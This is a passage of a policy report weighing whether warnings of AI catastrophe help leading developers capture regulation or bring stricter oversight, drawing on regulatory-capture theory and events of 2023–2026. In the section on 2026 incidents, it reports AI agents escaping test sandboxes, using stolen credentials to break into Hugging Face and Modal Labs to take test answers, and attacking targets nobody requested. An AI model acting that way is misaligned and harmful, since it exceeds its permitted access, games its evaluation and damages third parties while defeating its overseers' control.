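# Do Warnings of AI Catastrophe Help or Hinder Holding AI Developers to Account?

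## What the dispute over catastrophic AI warnings is about

Since 2023, executives, researchers and campaigners have publicly argued that advanced artificial intelligence could cause mass casualties, escape human control or end the human species. This report refers to these arguments as "catastrophic-risk discourse" or, for short, "catastrophic warnings". The extreme case is existential risk, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its own future. Many of those giving these warnings run or work for the companies that build the systems, which has made critics suspicious from the start.

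Critics say that warnings of AI catastrophe help incumbents, the few companies that lead in building the most capable models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples), shape regulation to suit themselves. They also say that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, which AI systems already cause or are alleged to cause, such as discrimination, the copying of protected works, loss of privacy, and self-harm encouraged by chatbots. Defenders answer that the warnings have led to legal duties and official scrutiny that AI developers would otherwise have escaped.

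### The warnings of 2023

The first warning to reach a wide public was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale technological risks. Its signatories, eventually more than 31,000, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No such pause followed. The signatories also asked for new regulatory authorities, tracking of highly capable systems, auditing and certification, and liability for harm that AI causes. They raised concerns about propaganda and job losses as well as loss of control.

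On 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a new AI licensing agency to a US Senate judiciary subcommittee. The agency would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence of a company that broke safety standards. Critics have raised this proposal repeatedly since then, because licensing can keep out competitors as well as dangerous products.

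Two weeks later Altman signed a much shorter statement, together with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the prize-winning AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Its single sentence, printed in full in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and listed that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), there was "a broad spectrum of important and urgent risks from AI", and people found the most severe ones difficult to raise. Unlike the March letter, the statement did not call for any particular law.

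Objections had begun with the March letter. Emily M. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, called it a "hot mess" and argued that such "doomer-ism" benefits AI companies by making them seem much more powerful than they are, according to a press column that the site techyes reposted as *Ai industry pause open letter societal harms*. The letter's organisers had cited a 2021 paper by Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues as evidence that AI poses profound risks. The four replied in a joint statement that speculation about powerful future systems was distracting people from the harm companies were already doing.

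### The incidents and warnings of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI had been testing the agents' cybersecurity skills. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased system, found an unknown software flaw that gave them access to the open internet. They then used stolen credentials and further exploits to enter Hugging Face's live systems and take the answers to the test. Hugging Face contained the intrusion on its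 own and reported it to law enforcement; OpenAI traced the activity to its own testing only days later. At about the same time, Anthropic announced that its models had also broken out of test environments and into real computer systems, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and both companies paused some of their evaluations.

On 28 July, one week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading laboratories published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), reproduces the text and counts 1,224 signatures. Just under half the signatories worked at Anthropic, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The signatories wrote that the companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or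 control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the request. Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, thinks it was deliberately vague about the dangers so that people with very different fears could sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction, complained that the letter was "softpedaling".

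Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation on 8 September in posts saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Fortune reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and promised a bill to pause AI development.

Four days later, Amodei (2026), the head of the company Coxon was leaving, called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI, and because a group of agents in the Hugging Face break-in had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He conceded that the incident hurt no one and did little economic damage, but feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He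 proposed outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among developers in democratic countries, and then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments.

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also builds AI models, replied within an hour that "Dario is right". Altman and Hassabis added their support the same day (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on technology, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Sacks wrote that if they did not, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season ploy. In November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined legislation but still rejected a general pause.

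Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, also revived the complaint about distraction in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). She objected that people were "once again" discussing existential risk while neglecting dangers that exist today, such as military AI, which already helps to kill people.

This makes the autumn of 2026 hard to interpret, because the break-ins would have drawn scrutiny even if no executive had ever mentioned extinction. The lead sponsors of three state laws on the most capable AI systems called the incidents a "warning shot" on 3 September, in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). A month earlier, the US congressman Josh Gottheimer (2026) had cited both the break-ins and the employees' letter when he called for mandatory rules in *STATEMENT*. The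 warnings and the break-ins also reinforce each other. A legislator who has heard three years of catastrophic warnings may well see a stolen set of test answers as the first sign of something worse, where another would see an ordinary computer crime. Laws passed before July 2026 are clearer evidence of what the warnings did by themselves.

### What it means to hold a developer to account

People use the word "accountability" so loosely that almost any policy can claim to provide it. Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, complained that the concept had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) proposes a narrow definition, in which accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may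 face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or even a journalist. Bovens had European officials and agencies in mind, but the definition also fits companies fairly well. Under it, an AI developer is accountable when it has a duty to explain its conduct to an outside body that can judge it and impose consequences.

Bovens argues that without possible consequences, an actor merely provides information and commits itself to nothing. Transparency alone is therefore not enough for accountability, since a company can publish a long safety document that no particular body has the job of examining. An executive's essay about the dangers of AI, however frank, is not enough either, because the executive chooses what to explain and to whom. For Bovens, the consequences can be fines, court orders, ruinous publicity, or a veto that blocks a decision. He also accepts obligations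 that an actor imposes on itself, such as voluntary audits. That seems generous where companies are concerned, since a company can usually stop submitting to voluntary audits.

Measures aimed at AI developers differ in how much of this relationship they create. A scale of five steps, running from information towards consequences, makes it possible to compare them:

1. Disclosure: the developer tells outsiders what it is building, how it manages the risks, or what has gone wrong. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in is an example.
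2. Outside checking: people independent of the developer examine its models or practices. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators, from organisations such as the testing group METR, the kind of access that employees have.
3. Power to stop a model: a public authority can block a release or force a withdrawal. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models went offline for several weeks in 2026 because of US export controls, Nolan reports.
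4. Penalties: an authority can punish a developer that breaks the rules. California's 2025 law on the most capable AI models, SB 53, allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.
5. Compensation for victims: injured people can obtain money from the developer. The parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide after long exchanges with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI for damages in August 2025.

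This order is approximate. A demanding disclosure rule may trouble a large company more than a small fine would, and a court can award damages where no statute requires disclosure. Whether the law requires a measure also matters (Anthropic's evaluators are there at its invitation), as does which harms the measure covers. A statute could impose heavy penalties for concealing catastrophic risks and still provide no remedy for someone injured by a chatbot.

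The warnings differ a good deal in what they would require of developers. The signatories of the March 2023 open letter wanted audits, a moratorium and liability. Altman's proposed licence would have given an agency the power to stop a model. The extinction statement and "Pacing the Frontier", as written, would not have placed a duty on any developer. So it is risky to assume that warnings of catastrophe share a single programme for regulation.

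### Regulatory capture

Sacks's charge has its roots in a 1971 article by the economist George Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation". Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its own regulation, which then operates "primarily for its benefit". He was attacking the belief that governments regulate only to correct market failures for the public good. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although readers now identify the article with the idea.

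Stigler treated regulation as a product that firms obtain from government, much as they obtain other products in a market. Carrigan and Coglianese explain that firms can use it to create barriers to entry for potential competitors. An AI licence could have this effect if it required every developer to pay for the same tests, lawyers and paperwork before releasing a model. A company with billions of dollars in revenue could absorb the cost, but a start-up might never reach the market.

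Regulatory capture means that rules or regulators serve the regulated industry, or its largest firms, at the public's expense. Stigler did not think every rule fits this description. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Quote of the Day* (2018), he allowed that regulation may be "thrust upon" an industry. Later readers have been more sceptical of his general thesis. A fiftieth-anniversary assessment in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first weakness of Stigler's article and gives its most famous line as the prime example. A company's support for a rule is therefore weak evidence of capture by itself. Stronger evidence would come from the rule's contents and enforcement, which show who bears the costs, who escapes them, and whether the public gets any protection.

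### Truth, sincerity and effect

Arguments about catastrophic warnings often mix three separate questions, one of which is whether the warnings are true. Soares, quoted by Mowshowitz, describes experts as divided between those who put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2–20% and those who put it above 90%. Studying statutes or lobbying will not settle that disagreement.

Another question is whether the speakers are sincere. Coxon denied that his fears were a "marketing stunt", and Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he gave up his equity in Anthropic to leave. His giving up the equity is fairly good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but we can infer little from it about the sincerity of executives who kept their shares. ABC News noted that those executives' companies were preparing to sell stock to the public.

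The answers to the other two questions don't determine what effect the warnings have. A sincere researcher with well-founded fears can still help incumbents if legislators respond by requiring a licence that only incumbents can afford, and an executive who exaggerates the danger to impress investors can still give legislators a reason to send inspectors. If OpenAI and Anthropic refused Sacks's dare to slow down voluntarily, that might count against their sincerity, but it would not show whom the rules prompted by their warnings would favour.

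The question is how catastrophic warnings affect efforts to hold AI developers to account. People who disagree about the risk of extinction, or about what Altman and Amodei want, can still investigate this by reading statutes, lobbying filings and court records.

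## The case that catastrophic warnings protect the leading developers

Critics of catastrophic warnings agree that the leading AI companies gain from them, but disagree about how. Some expect the warnings to lead to rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Others expect rules too weak to change anything, or think the companies mainly want publicity or a change of subject. Much of this argument goes back to Bruce Yandle's short 1983 article "Bootleggers and Baptists", which partly concerns alcohol regulation.

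### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1976, the economist Bruce Yandle began reviewing proposed federal regulations, many of which cost industry a great deal and achieved little. He expected companies to oppose them, but some company representatives feared that he and his colleagues would succeed in getting rid of the rules. His explanation, in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, was that companies often want protection from competition, and that a carefully written regulation can provide it while the public believes the rule exists only for its benefit.

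Yandle's example was the American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them too, because the laws shut their legal competitors for a day. Regulators were content because the rule was easy to administer. He thought such arrangements work best when there is a real public concern to address, as there was with alcohol. The theory does not require the Baptists to be dishonest or wrong about alcohol.

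The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. The leading AI companies are then the obvious bootleggers, but the comparison is inexact because a bootlegger ignores the Sunday law, while OpenAI and Anthropic would be among the first companies to need an AI licence. They would gain only if the licence hurt their rivals more. Another of Yandle's examples, the weavers of thirteenth-century London, is closer. They secured a provision in Magna Carta that required all cloth in the realm to have the dimensions of London cloth, a rule that applied to them too but that they already followed.

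Sixteen years later, Yandle called his theory "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*. The theory explains how moralists and profiteers can support the same law, but it can't show that the law is bad, since closing the bars on Sunday might also have reduced drunkenness.

### Costs that large companies bear more easily

Erick Erickson, a conservative commentator, makes the argument about costs in The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026). An audit costs about the same however much the audited company sells. If it cost $10 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend a thousandth of its revenue on it, and a start-up with $10 million would spend all of its revenue. Liability damages, by contrast, rise with the harm a product does. Erickson observes that Amodei's September essay asked Congress for transparency and third-party auditing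 but left out product liability, the measure likely to cost Anthropic more. He warns against repeating the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for forty years and never approved a new major carrier.

Sacks had made a similar charge a year earlier. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in an essay that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. According to Lee (2025), in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups. In September 2026 he added that the companies wanted antitrust law suspended so they could form a cartel. He could point to Amodei's own essay, in which Amodei had written that "for antitrust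 reasons" it would help if the government mediated, or at least enabled, talks between the companies about slowing down.

Doctorow (2026), in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, explains why AI companies would want a cartel. Customers can easily switch from one chatbot to another, and he reports that many of OpenAI's best customers did so after a major Anthropic update. Each company must therefore start paying for its next model before the last one has earned back its cost. The companies could avoid this by agreeing not to compete, but that would be illegal. They would also lose the market to Chinese open-weight models, which customers can download and run themselves, and which Doctorow puts only four months behind the best American ones. Fear of superintelligence could persuade a government to permit the agreement and keep the Chinese models out. Coulter (2026), writing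 from the political right in *Give Us a Monopoly or Everyone Dies!*, also accuses the companies of seeking a monopoly.

The argument about costs works only if the rules apply to small companies. A law that covers only developers above a certain size exempts start-ups, at least until they grow. Erickson expects an approval process based on model size to favour Anthropic because start-ups would not get through it, but this assumes that the process would apply to them. The cartel argument also depends on who is covered. If a slowdown bound only the leading American developers, they would give up their advantage, so the argument holds only if they also seek restrictions on Chinese and open models.

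### Thresholds that ordinary harms never reach

Other critics think the companies will get rules that barely affect them. One is Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research centre critical of the industry. In the institute's *What normal Americans, not AI companies, want for AI*, she says OpenAI always asks for regulation of artificial general intelligence, or of models above some threshold, and so leaves out everything it already sells.

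Talk of catastrophe makes such thresholds seem natural. If legislators think of AI's danger as mass death, they are likely to write a law that covers only mass death. That law would not cover a biased hiring system or a chatbot that encourages one teenager to harm himself, however often such cases occur.

The technology journalist Brian Merchant cites as an example a bill that Anthropic was circulating in Washington in October 2026. It would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. In *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, Merchant (2026) calls the proposal "a bad joke" and argues that none of that summer's incidents would have met that threshold.

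Merchant also claims that the bill would let AI models put dozens of lives at risk without penalty. That does not follow from the threshold, which limits when the government may block a model but does not stop a court from awarding damages or a prosecutor from bringing charges. The threshold would matter much more if the same law removed those other routes, so Merchant's argument is strongest where he points out that the bill also tried to override state laws.

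A weak rule might even be worse than none. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026), in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, built a mathematical model in which one company develops a general AI model and another adapts it for a particular use. Each decides how much to invest in safety and in performance. A badly designed minimum standard can lower overall safety, because the developer can rely on work that the law requires of the adapter and do less itself. But better-designed rules in the same mathematical model improve safety and leave both companies better off, so a rule that benefits Anthropic would not necessarily harm the public. The result is about incentives in a simplified world, and it doesn't show which kind of rule any actual bill contains.

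### Developers as the only competent experts

If AI is extraordinarily dangerous and hard to understand, a government needs experts to inspect it. A commentator in Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat* asks where these experts would come from. The field is small, and most people who can evaluate a leading model work for AI companies or for universities and think tanks that those companies fund. An audit law could then turn Anthropic's existing practices into the national standard.

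Sacks aims this objection at METR, the testing group that Amodei named as a suitable outside evaluator. Sacks considers METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Erickson traces some of the money behind the wider safety movement to Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, both early investors in Anthropic, and concludes that the company's owners are paying for the campaign to regulate it. That is an exaggeration, since they are two investors among many, but anyone choosing an auditor should want to know about such connections.

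Matt Stoller, who writes about monopolies, makes a broader complaint in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (2026). He accepts that the technology is improving and that some dangerous events have happened, but he sees a more immediate danger in letting the people who build AI decide how the public governs them. He also notes that Anthropic was about to sell shares at a valuation in the trillions while probably still losing money.

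Companies can influence policy without bribery by shaping which questions officials consider. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, and the experts most often named agenda-setting as the industry's channel of influence. If a company persuades officials to start with how to contain a superintelligence, it has already done much to determine whom they consult, and an expert on employment discrimination probably won't be among them.

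The shortage of independent experts is a problem, but it would exist without any warnings. It is a reason to distrust evaluation, but equally a reason for governments to train and pay their own evaluators. The US government already has a small body that does evaluations, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has tested some of the leading companies' models, according to ABC News.

### Attention drawn away from present harms

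The fullest historical argument about distraction comes from AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, begins in December 1953, when American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to respond to evidence that smoking was harmful by calling for more research. Other industries copied them, and even the nuclear industry always played down the catastrophes its reactors could cause. In his account, AI executives invented a different method, talking about enormous future dangers so that present ones look small and only the makers of the systems seem able to control them.

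Kayser-Bril's main evidence is a change in official language. A 2016 US government document and a 2021 European Commission document discussed AI's risks without listing the collapse of society among them. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated the words of the extinction statement and, seconds later, praised American companies' voluntary rules, which they had designed themselves. Kayser-Bril adds that she later pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act.

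The change in language is striking, but the rest of the sequence is weaker evidence than Kayser-Bril suggests. The AI Act became law in 2024, after von der Leyen had warned of extinction, and the Commission did not formally propose loosening it until November 2025. By then there were other reasons to weaken it, including complaints about European competitiveness. ChatGPT had also appeared between the 2021 document and the 2023 speech, which would have changed how officials talked about AI anyway.

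*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for AlgorithmWatch by Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), explains why distant dangers might suit a company. Its profits are safe if AI remains controllable, and they no longer matter if AI becomes uncontrollable and kills everyone. The danger doesn't threaten this year's revenue in either case, but a discrimination claim might.

Loi and his co-authors also object to the arithmetic that some philosophers use to rank risks. In its simplest form, this method measures the importance of preventing a disaster by multiplying its probability by the number of lives that would be lost. Once the calculation includes everyone who might live in the future, even a 1% chance of extinction outweighs any present injury. Loi and his co-authors reply that the probability is only somebody's opinion, with no record of past cases behind it, and that rights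 and dignity cannot be included in the multiplication. They take long-term risks seriously, and object mainly to a method in which the result of every comparison is fixed in advance.

The argument about profits leaves out the effect of regulation. The risk of extinction may not itself affect a company's profits, but a moratorium meant to prevent extinction would, as would a government order blocking the release of a finished model. Whether the companies are comfortable discussing the long-term danger therefore depends on what legislators do about it.

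Sarah Shoker, OpenAI's former geopolitics lead, thinks talk of unproven threats is more comfortable for Silicon Valley than talk of data centres' environmental effects, surveillance, warfare or the companies' own hacking incidents, according to ABC News's summary of her view. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, makes much the same complaint about data centres and war.

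All of them assume that attention to one danger reduces attention to another, which experiments can test. In September 2026 Paul Barrett, who writes on technology policy, attended a meeting in New Jersey that did not fit this pattern, as his neighbours questioned their congresswoman about both data centres and machines that improve themselves. In *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, Barrett (2026) nevertheless considers the executives' warnings a "misdirection play".

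### Danger as advertising

Merchant accused the companies of selling fear as early as spring 2023, in a *Los Angeles Times* column called "Afraid of AI? The startups selling it want you to be", which he discussed in Hendrix (2023), *Is OpenAI Cultivating Fear to Sell AI?*. The idea is that a machine powerful enough to end civilisation must also be able to handle ordinary business tasks such as a customer's accounts. Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who predict extinction are really claiming that their work matters more than anything else and deserves unprecedented investment. Doctorow calls this "criti-hype", in which critics repeat a salesman's claims and add that what the claims describe is bad.

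*The AI extinction narrative is winning out* (Merchant, 2026) traces the habit to the field's name. The computer scientist John McCarthy said in 1973 that he had invented the term "artificial intelligence" because he was trying to get money for a summer study in 1956.

Anthropic's sale of shares in November 2026 might seem to prove that catastrophic warnings protect the leading developers. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports that the company's registration statement contained more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, including "existential risks to humanity". Justin Brown reported in Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) that the company raised $81.3 billion and its shares ended their first day 17% above the offer price.

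That is good evidence that the warning did not frighten investors away, but weak evidence that it attracted them. They were also buying a share of a fast-growing business, and securities law requires companies to disclose risks. Erickson mentions a report that Anthropic's filing would also list public backlash against AI as a risk. If the company has to warn shareholders about that, it may not be gaining much from frightening the public.

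If successful advertising weakens accountability at all, it does so indirectly, by giving a company more money for lobbying and more prestige with the officials who are supposed to judge it.

### Two opposite fears of capture

Stoller and Sacks both accuse the AI companies of capturing regulation, but they mean nearly opposite things by it. Stoller, Merchant, AlgorithmWatch and Shoker worry that the public will get too little protection because the rules will have high thresholds and friendly inspectors and won't cover present harms. Sacks worries that legislators will impose too much regulation and that only the largest companies will survive it. Like the first group, the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed mostly feared that regulation would be absent, weak or lopsided. The same worry motivates AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, which sorts the industry's influence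 into 27 patterns.

The division only partly follows party lines. Doctorow, a critic from the left, shares Sacks's fear that the leading developers will shut out their rivals. Erickson, on the right, complains that Amodei left out liability, which many on the left also want.

The two fears conflict, so evidence for one can count against the other. If a state exempts every company with less than $500 million in revenue from its AI safety law, Sacks's worry about start-ups loses most of its force, but critics of weak rules can complain that the law misses many developers. If the state removes the exemption and adds heavy penalties, Sacks's worry becomes more serious and the complaint about weak rules becomes harder to sustain. The "state regulatory frenzy" that Sacks blames on Anthropic also counts against the view that the warnings have produced only empty gestures. Merchant regards the remedy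 that many opponents of regulation prefer, a federal law overriding the states, as a prize for the industry.

A single law could still justify both complaints. Congress might require every developer, large or small, to buy an expensive audit from a short list of approved evaluators, and in return protect audited companies from lawsuits. Small companies would struggle to pay for the audit, and people injured by the large ones would be unable to sue. This is the most worrying version of the case against the warnings. To establish it, critics would have to show, rather than just allege "capture", that a particular law both shifts costs onto rivals and takes remedies away from the public.

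### Whether the speakers mean it

Many critics add that the executives do not believe their own warnings. Barrett, like Sacks, tells Amodei to slow down Anthropic without waiting for the government. Kayser-Bril recalls that Musk and other executives called for a moratorium in March 2023 but none of them observed it.

A sincere executive might still refuse to slow down alone, fearing that a less careful competitor would take the lead. OpenAI has also done a little of what Barrett asks. A spokesperson told ABC News in September 2026 that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

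In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the widely read blogger Scott Alexander (2026) calls stories of a corporate plot "clearly false" for three reasons. The first is that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or higher. He also lists people who gave up or risked money to speak, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it.

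Alexander's second reason is that the executives were worried before they had companies to promote. Amodei took part in a long debate on the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, when he had no job in the technology industry. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he was already discussing how to get rival organisations to cooperate on safety. Page Hedley, an adviser he hired that year, suggested that OpenAI build a coalition of AI laboratories to avoid a "catastrophic" arms race. Hedley remembers that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win.

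The last reason is that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". This has some merit, because a company that tells legislators its product might kill everyone is inviting them to ban it, and most companies would choose a safer way to advertise.

Alexander's evidence is uneven. He describes Hinton as unaffiliated with a major AI company, yet Hinton worked at Google until 2023, as Alexander himself says. The survey shows that the fear is common among researchers, which makes it more plausible that an executive is sincere but doesn't show what any particular executive believes. The record of Amodei's early views is much better evidence, because he can hardly have invented them in 2013 to help a company founded in 2021. It is weaker evidence about Altman or Musk. Overall, Alexander gives good reason to reject the idea that the industry made up the danger to sell its products or shut out competitors.

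But most of the mechanisms critics describe could work without a conspiracy. Officials frightened by sincere warnings can write a law about mass death and then neglect a chatbot's effect on a single family. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives agreed on their strategy in a secret meeting; he suspects they noticed that the story worked and kept telling it. Even the 2017 plan that suggests Amodei is sincere would have given a coalition of AI laboratories a leading role, which is the arrangement Stoller objects to.

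Some critics also admit that the warnings may work against the companies. Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, rejects the idea that AI will exterminate humanity but thinks the fear may strengthen the movement against the big technology companies. Houser (2026), in *The Other AIs*, believes that awe at AI's power brings the companies money, and is frustrated to see this happening again. But she counts it as good news that the latest alarm has more lawmakers talking seriously about regulation, with new action from states and cities and a bipartisan safety bill in Congress. That bill had stalled by late September.

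## The case that catastrophic warnings bring stricter oversight

Many advocates of strict rules warn of AI catastrophe themselves but distrust the companies that do the same. Yoshua Bengio signed the extinction statement in 2023 and the next year supported a California bill on catastrophic AI risks, which OpenAI opposed. Encode, a youth-led advocacy group, co-sponsored that bill and its successor, SB 53, and backed an attempt in court to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company. These advocates value the warnings because legislators, courts and employees can use them, regardless of what Altman or Amodei intended.

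### Acting before anyone is hurt

A court can usually make a company compensate people only after it has injured them. The prospect of paying damages makes companies careful about most harms, but it works badly for the largest ones, because a company cannot pay more than it owns and nobody can sue after human extinction. If disasters that large are possible, the law has to require precautions in advance, and legislators will rarely do that unless someone has persuaded them that the danger is real.

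*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) makes this case in detail. Four of its 24 authors were affiliated with OpenAI, two with Google DeepMind and one with Microsoft; most of the others worked at universities or think tanks. The paper covers highly capable, adaptable models that could pose severe risks to public safety. The word "could" is deliberate, because many of the proposed precautions apply before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. Harmful abilities can appear unexpectedly, and developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model that the public already has. Models can also spread in ways that a later fine cannot reverse. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for copies of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted it on several websites.

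They wanted experts, companies and consumer representatives to develop safety standards together, and governments to require registration and reporting so that officials would know what developers were building. To enforce the standards, they suggested letting an authority impose penalties, or requiring a licence to release a frontier model and perhaps also to develop one. They compared licensing to the rules for medicines, which a company can sell only after proper testing. They thought a licence would be excessive for the AI systems of 2023 and should wait for evidence of large-scale danger.

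Some of these proposals are now law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have enacted rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most capable models. California also adopted penalties and some whistleblower protections, both of which Anderljung and colleagues had proposed. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and report serious incidents. Licensing, the most demanding proposal and the one that critics of Altman's testimony feared most, has not become law in the United States.

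The prediction is the weak point of any rule against a predicted harm. Under the 2023 proposals, each developer would assess its own model and outsiders would then check the assessment. The companies would still supply most of the information about how dangerous their models are, so critics can fairly object to that.

### Sparing small companies

Anderljung and colleagues warned that licensing could concentrate power in the companies that held licences, and that rules might favour the industry because officials depend on it for expertise. They recommended subsidies to help smaller developers comply, powers to stop abuses of market dominance, and waiting periods before former regulators could work for companies they had regulated. A legislature could still adopt licensing without these safeguards.

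A size threshold is a simpler safeguard. If a duty applies only above a very large amount of computing power or revenue, OpenAI and Anthropic have to pay for Erickson's $10 million audit, but a start-up does not. Catastrophic warnings make such thresholds easy to justify, since the abilities people fear most are likely to appear first in the largest and most expensive models. But there is little reason to exempt a small software company from a law against discrimination in hiring.

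Critics can reply that a threshold exempting small companies also exempts any harm those companies cause. Governor Gavin Newsom made a similar point when he vetoed the first California bill in 2024, arguing that smaller, specialised models could be just as disruptive. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that their approach partly relied on frontier models remaining expensive to build. If millions of people could make one, they wrote, it might be better to regulate how people use the models.

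### A danger the developer has already described

People who sue for negligence generally have to show that the harm was foreseeable. A developer that has publicly described a danger will find it hard to argue that nobody could have expected it. When Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September 2026, he wrote that an extra year or two could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong", as quoted in PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). If a swarm of Anthropic's agents later shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital could quote him in its complaint and ask what the company had done since.

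Officials can use the warnings in the same way. On 5 October 2026 the New York City Council questioned representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta about AI's dangers. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) reported that SpaceX's AI division had responded to a subpoena but was not expected to send anyone. *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026) reported that none of the four companies could put a number on the worst-case risk. Companies whose leaders had never mentioned such a risk could have dismissed the question as science fiction.

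New York City's elected Public Advocate, Jumaane Williams, asked AI industry leaders which guardrail they would "push back the hardest" against. The Public Advocate's *NYC Public Advocate Questions A.I. Industry Leaders About Dangers and Safeguards* (2026) explains that he asked this to find out what lawmakers should pursue. Williams took the danger of losing control of AI seriously and assumed that the companies would resist the rules that mattered.

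In court, though, evidence that a company foresaw one harm doesn't show that it foresaw another. An executive's statement about human extinction does little for parents whose child a chatbot encouraged to commit suicide. They need evidence that the company knew its chatbot might do this. A company could even cite its warnings as proof that it was candid and careful.

### Insiders who speak out

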